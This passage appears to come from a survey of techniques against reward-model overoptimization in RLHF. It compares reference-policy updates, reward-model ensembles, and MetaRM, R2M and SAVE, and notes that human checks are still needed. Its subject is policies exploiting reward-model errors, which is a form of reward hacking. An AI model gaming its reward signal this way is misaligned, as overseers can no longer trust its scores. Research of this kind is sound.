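The win rates don't show which method is best, because most of the experiments used different policies, tasks and judges. Moving the reference policy is the easiest change to try, since it needs no new network or retraining, but it lets the policy move further from text that people have judged. There is better evidence that an ensemble of reward models with varied pretraining reduces random errors, but building one takes much more compute.

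Human judgments are still needed to check the results. MetaRM, R2M and SAVE all encourage larger differences between a reward model's scores, but larger differences don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on people or GPT-4 to judge when further rounds had stopped helping.
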